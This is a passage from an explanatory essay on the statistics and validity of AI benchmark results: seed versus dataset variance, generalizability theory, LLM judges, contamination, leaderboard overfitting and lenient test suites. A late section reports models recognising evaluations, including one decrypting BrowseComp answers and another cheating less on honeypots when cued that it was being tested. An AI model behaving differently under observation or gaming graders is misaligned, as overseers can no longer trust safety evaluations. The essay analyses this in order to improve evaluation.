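The invented paper gives a value for each. On the second dataset, method A's scores had a variance of 4 and baseline B's had a variance of 1, so the lead in a single pair of runs has a variance of 5. The three leads of +5, +2 and −1 have a variance of 9. If the single-pair variance is also 5 on the other two datasets, seed noise contributes 5/3 to this 9, because each lead is an average over three pairs of runs. The remaining 7.33 is the variance between datasets.

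| Datasets | Seeds on each | Pairs of runs | Standard error, all datasets of this type | Standard error, tested datasets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

For a claim about all datasets of this type, ten times as many seeds would reduce the standard error only from 1.73 to 1.58, and no number of seeds would reduce it below 1.56. Using nine datasets with one seed each would reduce it to 1.17 with no more training than the original study. In the formula, the seed term depends only on the total number of runs, so spreading a fixed number of runs over more datasets always lowers the standard error.

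Adding seeds sometimes helps more than adding datasets. A firm that handles only the three kinds of document in the three datasets can drop the first term of the formula, and going from three seeds to thirty would then cut its standard error from 0.75 to 0.24. Extra seeds also matter more when results vary widely from seed to seed. If the variance were 30 between seeds and only 0.5 between datasets, going from three seeds to thirty would cut the standard error from 1.87 to 0.71, while spreading the original nine pairs of runs over nine datasets would leave it near 1.87.

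New datasets can also be expensive to find and prepare. If preparing one costs $c$ times as much as a pair of runs, the most economical number of seeds per dataset is

$$S = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{dataset}}}}$$

With the invented variances and $c = 10$, this gives 2.6, so three seeds would be sensible. If adding a dataset takes no more resources than a pair of runs, one seed is enough.

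Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured a case where repetition under identical conditions helps a lot. They gave 12 language models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 answers per model and prompt. Variation between repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas per answer, while differences between prompts accounted for 4.2%. For the originality of the ideas, prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance and repeated answers for 10.6%.

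By these figures, someone comparing the models with a single prompt could remove about 68% of the error variance in the number of ideas by collecting ten answers instead of one. For originality, the reduction would be 42%, because the differences between the models depend more on the prompt. Ten different prompts with one answer each would remove 90% for both measures.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

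Authors who compute an error bar from seeds and then make a claim about all datasets are using the last column of the table when they need the second-to-last. Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after the title of a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Clark criticised language research in which experimenters tested a sample of words and generalised to the whole language.

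An experiment might test whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, using 20 words of each kind. The chosen nouns may happen to be more familiar than the verbs. Testing more people will measure the response to these 40 words more precisely, but it won't correct for an unlucky choice of words. An analysis that treats the words as a fixed factor doesn't account for this luck. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases, false alarms were at least ten times as common as intended.

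The invented paper is also vulnerable to this. Suppose A and B are equally good on average over all datasets of this type, with the variances above. If the researchers treat their three datasets as fixed and use a test meant to give 5% false alarms, they will declare one method better about 40% of the time. With thirty seeds per dataset, this rises to about 77%. Extra seeds make the mistake more likely because they shrink the error bar without correcting for the choice of datasets.

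Clark proposed combining two tests. The first, $F_1$, treats people as random and the second, $F_2$, treats words as random. The combined statistic is

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

which is always smaller than either. If $F_1 = 6$ and $F_2 = 5$, both pass a typical threshold of about 4.4, but the combined value is only 2.7. Researchers on language often run the two tests separately instead. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on the same mistake in brain imaging, this doesn't keep false alarms at the intended rate. Its alternative is a single model with random effects for both participants and stimuli.

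Schuurman (2011), summarising work by Raaijmakers and colleagues, notes that carefully matching or counterbalancing words greatly reduces the bias in $F_1$ from treating materials as fixed. Paired comparisons in machine learning help in a similar way, but they do not remove a method's tendency to do better on some datasets than on others (the 7.33 in the example). Forster and Dickinson found that tests that correct for random materials were very conservative when the words varied little, so in that case the tests would miss many real effects.

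The wording of a prompt and the choice of grader are materials too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied comparisons of chatbot answers scored by LLM judges, language models that grade other models' output. The target was the average result over three judges and five wordings of the instructions. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval did reasonably well on 100 comparisons. On 2,000 comparisons it contained the target only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the average for that one judge and wording.

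Messing also reanalysed results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, a general treatment of such problems for educational and psychological tests, in a 1963 article and a 1972 book. NIST's mixed model for test questions uses the same idea of splitting up the variance.

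A facet is a condition of the measurement, such as the examiner, the test form or the day, that could have been different without making the score less acceptable. Its variance component is the amount of variance it contributes. Combinations of facets also have variance components. Researchers estimate the components in a pilot, called a G study, and use them to plan the main study, called a D study (for "decision").

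Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrate this with a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers spoke to each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The lasting differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The interviewers' inconsistency from one survivor to another contributed 1.82, the raters' inconsistency 0.27, and unexplained error 1.58. With $n_I$ interviewers and $n_R$ raters, the share of the variance that reflects real differences between survivors is

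$$G = \frac{1.84}{1.84 + \dfrac{1.82}{n_I} + \dfrac{0.27}{n_R} + \dfrac{1.58}{n_I n_R}}$$

This generalizability coefficient is 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each, which gives four ratings per survivor. With the same number of ratings, four interviewers and one rater would give 0.62, while one interviewer and four raters would give only 0.45. With a single interviewer, no number of raters could raise the coefficient above 1.84/(1.84 + 1.82), or 0.50.

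The coefficient depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. In the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2025) stresses that the investigator decides which prompts and raters count as acceptable, since the theory has no standard definition of either. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule for making this decision before seeing the data. Under their rule, if the reported result names a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt), researchers should treat the setting as fixed and report each value separately. If the result doesn't name the setting and any value could stand in for any other, they should average over its values. When in doubt, they should treat the setting as fixed.

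Li and Ni show why averaging over the wrong setting is risky. They tested two small language models on 2,365 school science questions, using 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. Most involved Llama-3.2-3B, whose drop on the science questions disappeared when the examples were given as earlier turns of a chat. The reversals may therefore partly reflect one model's trouble with one format.

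### Prompts, judges and questions

Messing applied generalizability theory to the software pipelines that score language models. Leaving out temperature and some smaller terms, the variance of an average score over $N$ questions, $V$ prompt wordings and $M$ judges is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question×judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt×judge}}}{VM}$$

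Each kind of repetition reduces only the uncertainty terms that are divided by its count. Adding more questions, for example, does not reduce the error from a judge who is too lenient with every answer.

In a safety test by Messing, three judges decided whether each of 141 answers from four language models was safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge added 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

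On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge scored with an answer key instead of a judge, most of the variance came from the questions, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7%. A researcher with money for more model calls should therefore spend it on more judges for the safety test and more questions for MMLU. These shares depend on which prompts are included. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many of the responses were cut off. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

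Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, examined how well LLM judges can rank systems, each a language model with a particular prompt setup. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from MT-Bench, two other well-known benchmarks, and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on those questions differed widely.

When all systems have the same judge, general strictness cancels out. The problem is a judge who likes some systems more than other judges do. Like the single interviewer in the survivor study, a single judge puts a ceiling on the coefficient:

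$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system×judge}}}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of questions, so adding questions can't raise the ceiling. Researchers conventionally regard a coefficient of 0.8 as adequate.

| Questions | Ceiling with one judge, from all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling with one judge, from six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
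|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Anand's selection | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

The nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, so Anand treats the result from the six current models as the main one. The ceiling exists with any set of judges, but its height depends on which judges a researcher would accept.

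The ceiling and the number of judges needed also depend on the grading method. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems. With that method, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to run every comparison in both orders.

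Anand also calculated that the smallest difference a single judge could reliably detect on MT-Bench's 80 questions was 0.54 on the five-point scale. Seventeen improvements from published papers were all smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 on the same scale. The threshold allows for possible disagreement between judges. A paper that claims only that one named judge gave its system a higher score can use a lower threshold, but its result is weaker evidence that the system is better.

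### Variances estimated from a few datasets

To plan a study this way, researchers need a pilot that varies every facet they care about, preferably in all combinations. They also need each repeat request to generate a new response. In Anand's study, the service that ran the models initially returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of repeat requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

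The hardest requirement to meet is a large enough number of values for each facet. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's Achilles heel. They give the variance of such an estimate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\sigma}^2) = \frac{1}{c^2}\sum_q \frac{2\,MS_q^2}{df_q}$$

where each mean square $MS_q$ measures one kind of spread, $df_q$ is its degrees of freedom, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the design. In the invented paper, $c$ is 3, the number of seeds. The mean square between datasets is 27, with two degrees of freedom, and the mean square between seeds is 5, with six. The estimate of 7.33 for the dataset variance therefore has a standard error of about 9.1, larger than the estimate itself.

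Thirty seeds per dataset would reduce that standard error only to 7.5, whereas nine datasets with three seeds each would reduce it to 4.5. The estimated variance between datasets is negative when the leads differ less between datasets than seed noise alone would predict. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative value with zero. But if the true variances were 7.33 between datasets and 5 between seeds, a study with three datasets and three seeds per dataset would produce a negative estimate about one time in six. Researchers who accepted the resulting zero would conclude that datasets don't matter and spend the rest of their budget on seeds.

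The interval of −5.5 to +9.5 for A's average lead doesn't have this problem, because it uses the total spread of the three leads without separating variation between datasets from variation between seeds. It also accounts for how imprecisely three datasets estimate that spread. The standard errors in the first table assume that the two variances are known, so they are useful for comparing designs but too small for reporting a result.

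A large number of evaluations doesn't compensate for having few benchmarks. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six language models on four safety benchmarks, calling the models directly and through three kinds of scaffold. The generalizability analysis, which used the five models with complete data, gave a coefficient of 0.251 for a combined safety score. The 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score could be very unreliable or very reliable. Leaving out one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and restoring data that Gringras had excluded lowered it to zero. The projected coefficient for 12 benchmarks and eight ways of calling the models was 0.51, but this projection relies on the same uncertain variance estimates.

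Messing's finding about safety judges has a similar weakness, since three judges leave only two degrees of freedom. The judges' total share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them, so no single judge was responsible for the finding, but this check doesn't measure how much a wider selection of judges would vary.

Noise weakens the correlation between two measures. The textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities, but this can be worse than no correction when the reliabilities are poorly estimated. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are to classify, each averaged over two training seeds. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in size, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. Their method corrects only when both reliabilities are clearly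 above zero. With 500 simulated examples, its error was less than half that of the uncorrected correlation.

### Errors that all judges share

Averaging over judges reduces the effect of their disagreements but not of the mistakes they share. Anand compared LLM judges with three human experts on a test of article summaries. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with the experts' ranking of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and levelled off well before the largest design.

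In a more serious case, Hardy and Kim (2026, *Knowledge without Wisdom*) asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of experts and with how much the teachers' students had learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in the mismatch between ratings and learning. Some of the rest may come from the learning measure, which is noisy and the same for every model. But combining the models' ratings made them match learning less well, even when Hardy and Kim gave more weight to models that did well on teaching benchmarks or counted only unanimous votes.

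## What must be true for a score to show an ability

More reruns could have made the lesson ratings in Hardy and Kim's study more consistent without making them a better measure of teaching. A claim that a score shows an ability rests on assumptions about the test itself, and reruns cannot check those assumptions.

### A score plus assumptions

Psychologists met this problem long ago, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call the study of what justifies a conclusion from a test score validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks and write its central idea as

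$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models, $A$ for the assumptions and $I$ for the inference. Validity in this sense belongs to a conclusion and not to a test, so the same benchmark can support one claim and fail to support another. They distinguish five inferences, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | What it concludes | What has to be true |
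|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would score about the same on new cases from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come as independent draws from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It is that good at the task itself, such as image classification | The problem captures the task, the data represent its range, and the metric reflects success |
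| Predictability | Nobody could do better than the best score so far | The models are diverse enough, the dataset is large enough, and it includes the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups, and has no harmful wider effects |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones are often enough for a modest claim. For example, a claim that one model is better than another can still hold if an error lowers every model's score equally.

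The claim "improves reasoning" in the invented abstract depends on the first three inferences in the table, which have eight conditions between them. A reader who is 95% sure of each condition, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 66% sure that all eight hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, however strong the other steps are. Adding a thousand questions to a test strengthens only the condition that the test is large enough, which may not have been the weak point.

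Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The narrower inference may need other conditions, so researchers may have to repeat these steps several times.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Freiesleben and Zezulka try the procedure on a negative claim. The Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017, used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families in large US cities for 15 years. Participants tried to predict six outcomes for the children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. They submitted 160 models, from simple statistical formulas to elaborate machine learning. The score was

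$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everybody scores 0. The best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent was laid off. Even at 0.23, the typical error is only about 12% smaller than that of somebody who always guesses the average.

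The organisers scored the models on survey answers that nobody outside had seen, so the scores are sound evidence of how well the models generalize. The ranking of the models was unstable, and for grades, redrawing the test data changed the winner more than half the time. That would ruin a claim about which method was best, but it hardly affects the claim that all the methods did badly. Their poor performance does not necessarily mean that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

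The later steps are weaker. Another study predicted the hourly wages of people in their 40s with a score of 0.53, so some outcomes are much more predictable than others. The survey also concentrated on poorer families, whose lives are less stable than average, and on adolescence, a volatile age.

The predictability step has the most serious gaps. The 160 models were diverse, but they had to learn from data with about three times as many variables as families (about 13,000 variables on roughly 4,200 families). The data also lacked important facts. When sociologists interviewed 40 of the families, mostly to find out why the predictions of grades had been wrong, they learned that one girl who did better than expected had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't asked about. No survey could have captured some other causes, such as events after the last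 interview.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, and that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. This narrower claim is still useful to a government considering an algorithm to decide who gets help. Whether the government should use one also depends on fairness and possible harm, because abandoning a useful forecast and trusting a bad one can both hurt the people concerned.

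Claims that a language model lacks an ability need the same caution. Llama-3.2-3B did poorly on Li and Ni's science questions, but not when the worked examples were in a different format, so the low score did not show that the model was unable to answer them.

### Test questions in the training data

A score can also be too high. The generalization step requires that the test data be independent of the model. Contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data, violates this requirement. Developers usually look for contamination by searching for matching strings, but this misses semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem in different words.

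Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish that data. They searched 1% of the general text from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages. For each test item, a program found the training examples closest in meaning, and another language model judged which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the seven standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, an error the Olmo team has since corrected.

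Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning problems, into halves and trained the model on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as much as on the half whose rewritten versions the model had seen. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR problems made almost no difference. On TrueDetective, a separate set of mysteries, the score stayed near 28%. They call this pattern shallow generalization.

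Keeping half of the MuSR questions secret would not have exposed the problem, because the score on the secret half rose too. The model had become better at MuSR questions, including new ones. But the score no longer supported predictions about its performance on other benchmarks, or the conclusion that it had become better at reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed, though. The model was already barely above chance on TrueDetective, so an unchanged score there shows little. In programming, the gain did carry over to a different set of problems, with duplicates of MBPP problems raising accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%.

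In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each of 125 problems. On the other 125 problems, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones. The rate of four duplicates per problem in 10,000 examples came from MBPP, whose simple tasks, such as flattening a nested list, are common wherever people write code. That rate may be far too high for an unusual benchmark, and the search found no duplicates of MuSR itself in Olmo's data. For the Olmo model, more than half of the gap arose because the clean version got worse late in training.

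Even a much smaller effect could account for the 2-point lead in the invented paper if A's training data contained such duplicates and B's did not. The lead would reappear with every new seed, because every run would use the same data. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on the main benchmark but not on the control would be a warning sign.

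They also take seriously the objection that shallow generalisation doesn't matter to users if developers manage to put every common task into the training data. Such a model may be useful, but the evidence then supports a claim only about the tasks that the training covered, and a reader with an uncommon task still doesn't know what to expect.

### Using the same test again and again

A test can lose its independence even if nobody ever sees the questions. Suppose a leaderboard hides 500 true/false questions but reports the score of every entry. Somebody submits 500 sets of random answers, and by luck about half score above 50%. For each question, this person then takes a majority vote over all the sets, after reversing the answers in those that scored below 50%. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the expected score of the vote is about

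$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 500 submissions and 500 questions, that is 79%. On new questions the vote would be right half the time.

Ordinary researchers don't submit random answers, but they keep the changes that raise their score and drop the others. To report an accurate score for each of $k$ submissions, however entrants use the earlier scores, a leaderboard needs a number of test questions that grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to a million would require a test 100 times as large. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder leaderboard, which changes its published score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. The required size then grows with $\log k$, so the same increase in submissions requires a test only three times as large.

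Researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the best previous score unintentionally protect the test in much the same way. This may explain why reusing the test has done less harm than is theoretically possible. Other researchers reviewed more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and found little evidence of severe overfitting to the leaderboard.

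Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has many criteria. One model may be best at coding, another at translation and a third on some weighted average of the two, and each new best result reveals a little more about the hidden questions. They prove that in the worst case, the $\sqrt{k}$ requirement applies again once the number of criteria is proportional to $\log k$.

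They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each entry was a program that sent each prompt to one of two existing models at random, and a vote like the one above combined these programs. One version of the leaderboard published the results of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks. With this feedback, the final program took first place on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When the leaderboard published only new records in a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials on average, with rates from 1% to 76% on individual benchmarks.

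The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development causes similar damage. However, the reassuring evidence on reuse comes mostly from leaderboards with one score, and most language models are now compared on many scores at once.

### When the scoring is wrong

SWE-bench Verified checks agents' repairs with automated tests from the software projects. The projects' developers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair can pass them and still be wrong. In one problem, the code had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 repairs passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

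In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write stricter tests. The model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. Then it produced plausible but faulty repairs that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 repairs that had passed the old ones, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the leader's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

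The usual 95% interval around the leader's original score runs from about 75% to 82%, well above 62%. That interval accounts for luck in the choice of problems, but not for errors in how the tests judge repairs. Ten more runs scored with the same tests would have repeated those errors. A paired comparison wouldn't have removed them either, because they didn't affect all agents equally. The leader had been 1.4 points ahead of the agent in second place, but with the stricter tests it fell to fifth, 3.2 points behind that agent.

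Stricter tests can also wrongly reject a good repair that differs from the official one. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems, found new tests that did this in 53 of them, and corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 problems reduces the average drop to 11.2 points. In a sample of 100 rejected repairs, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The true size of the inflation is therefore uncertain, but overly strict tests are unlikely to explain most of it.

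Tests can be too lenient even when the problems are hard. On 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had scored only 46%, stricter tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average.

A scoring rule can also work as designed and still be a poor measure of the task. In the ImageNet challenge, for years the main benchmark for image recognition, a model made five guesses per photograph and was right if one of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as a success. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects in the street behind the dog fails. About a fifth of the images had more than one plausible label.

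### Models that recognise a test

Recent language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, whereas an image classifier processes a handwritten digit the same way whether it comes from MNIST or from an envelope. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 in some cases worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the benchmark's answers. It also reports that answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model could come across them while searching.

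If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test no longer samples its behaviour in use. The problem is worst for safety tests, which are meant to show what a model does when nothing indicates that it is being checked.

Anthropic measured how often evaluation awareness affected the behavior of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

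cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A simple calculation shows why a reader needs one. Take the 1% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean trials, and suppose that in 43% of those trials the model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Only 171 trials would then be informative, and the bound would rise to 1.75%. Even this figure assumes that the remaining 171 resemble ordinary use, although they may simply be the trials with the least temptation.

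A model's written reasoning can't settle whether it was aware of being tested, because that awareness doesn't always appear there, as Anthropic noted of Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the same month, Anthropic judged that such awareness had so far had modest effects on the behaviour of another model, Sonnet 5, even though that model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally.

An experiment with a newer model found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that evaluators plant to see whether a model will cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with an extra line stating that the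 task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

Fable 5.2 also cheated on only about 10% of attempts across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the 10% partly reflects how well the model spots honeypots. The work took a couple of days and tested one very blatant cue in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The method is still a good template, since evaluators can run the same task with and without a cue and report the difference. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that they would have to repeat this check for each new model.

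### Whether any benchmark can measure a general ability

Even if a test is free of contamination and scored correctly, and models behave in it as they do in use, it may not measure the ability it is said to measure. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures that ability. A test has lower construct validity if it leaves out part of the ability or rewards something else, such as familiarity with the question format.

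Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can have construct validity for a general ability such as "language understanding". Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds the world outside. They say benchmarks for general abilities are likewise presented as complete but cover only a limited set of tasks, and that adding more tasks won't solve the problem.

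Their best evidence is how the benchmarks' contents were chosen. GLUE's developers asked colleagues informally for language tasks to include and received 30 suggestions. They then dropped tasks mainly for practical reasons, such as licences, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. They did not base the choice on a theory of what understanding a language involves, and they neglected negation and the ways meaning depends on context. ImageNet's developers wanted to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Search results for "wedding", or even "spice", look very different when the search is in Hindi.

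Like Demšar, Raji and colleagues distrust averages of accuracy over different tasks. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who argues that 80% accuracy may be enough for telling irises apart, but identifying wild mushrooms that are safe to eat requires 99% or more.

Nobody can list all the tasks that make up "language understanding" or draw from them at random. This is a more serious problem than a benchmark being finite, since every exam and opinion poll is finite too. A statistician can treat three reasoning datasets as a random factor in a formula, but doing so doesn't define reasoning.

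Raji and colleagues want researchers to use benchmarks for specific tasks with a known context. They want broader abilities studied by other means, such as tests designed around one skill at a time, error analysis, and experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give benchmarks somewhat more credit. They accept that an ImageNet score is a poor estimate of how often a model would be right about images in general. But researchers mainly used the benchmark to compare models. The rankings have largely held on other image collections, as Hardt also argues, and that is enough for tracking progress. Several techniques that spread because they raised ImageNet scores became standard in deep learning, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

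This reply depends on evidence that rankings carry over, which image classification has but many newer fields don't. A ranking can change when the scoring improves, as it did for the coding agents. Even for ImageNet, the order of the models is more trustworthy than the differences between their scores, since the gains shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image. A hospital or a mushroom picker also can't learn from a ranking whether the best model is good enough.

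For abilities of language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two conditions to those in the table. Researchers need a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and they need test items that represent the observations the theory predicts. They concede that psychologists have struggled for decades to meet such conditions for humans, and that tests designed for people may not suit language models.

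Even a rough theory of reasoning would let researchers test an abstract's claim that method A improves reasoning. If the claim is true, A's lead should grow with the number of steps a question requires and nearly vanish on questions that require only recalling a fact. The lead should also survive a change of answer format. If A instead leads by the same two points on every kind of question, it may have improved something more basic, such as how reliably the model follows instructions. The gain would still be real, but it would be wrong to describe it as an improvement in reasoning.

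## Whether results carry over to new data, tasks and models

The abstract of the invented paper implies that method A would also beat baseline B on questions, tasks and models that the researchers never tried. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step to other benchmarks extrapolation and list the conditions it needs. Several teams have tested directly whether results carry over by repeating old comparisons under new conditions. Absolute scores, rankings and reported failures of models held up to very different degrees.

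### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They followed the original instructions and tried to change as little as possible. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. Then they tested dozens of existing models on the new images, some ten years old and some the best of 2018.

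Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Original ImageNet images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
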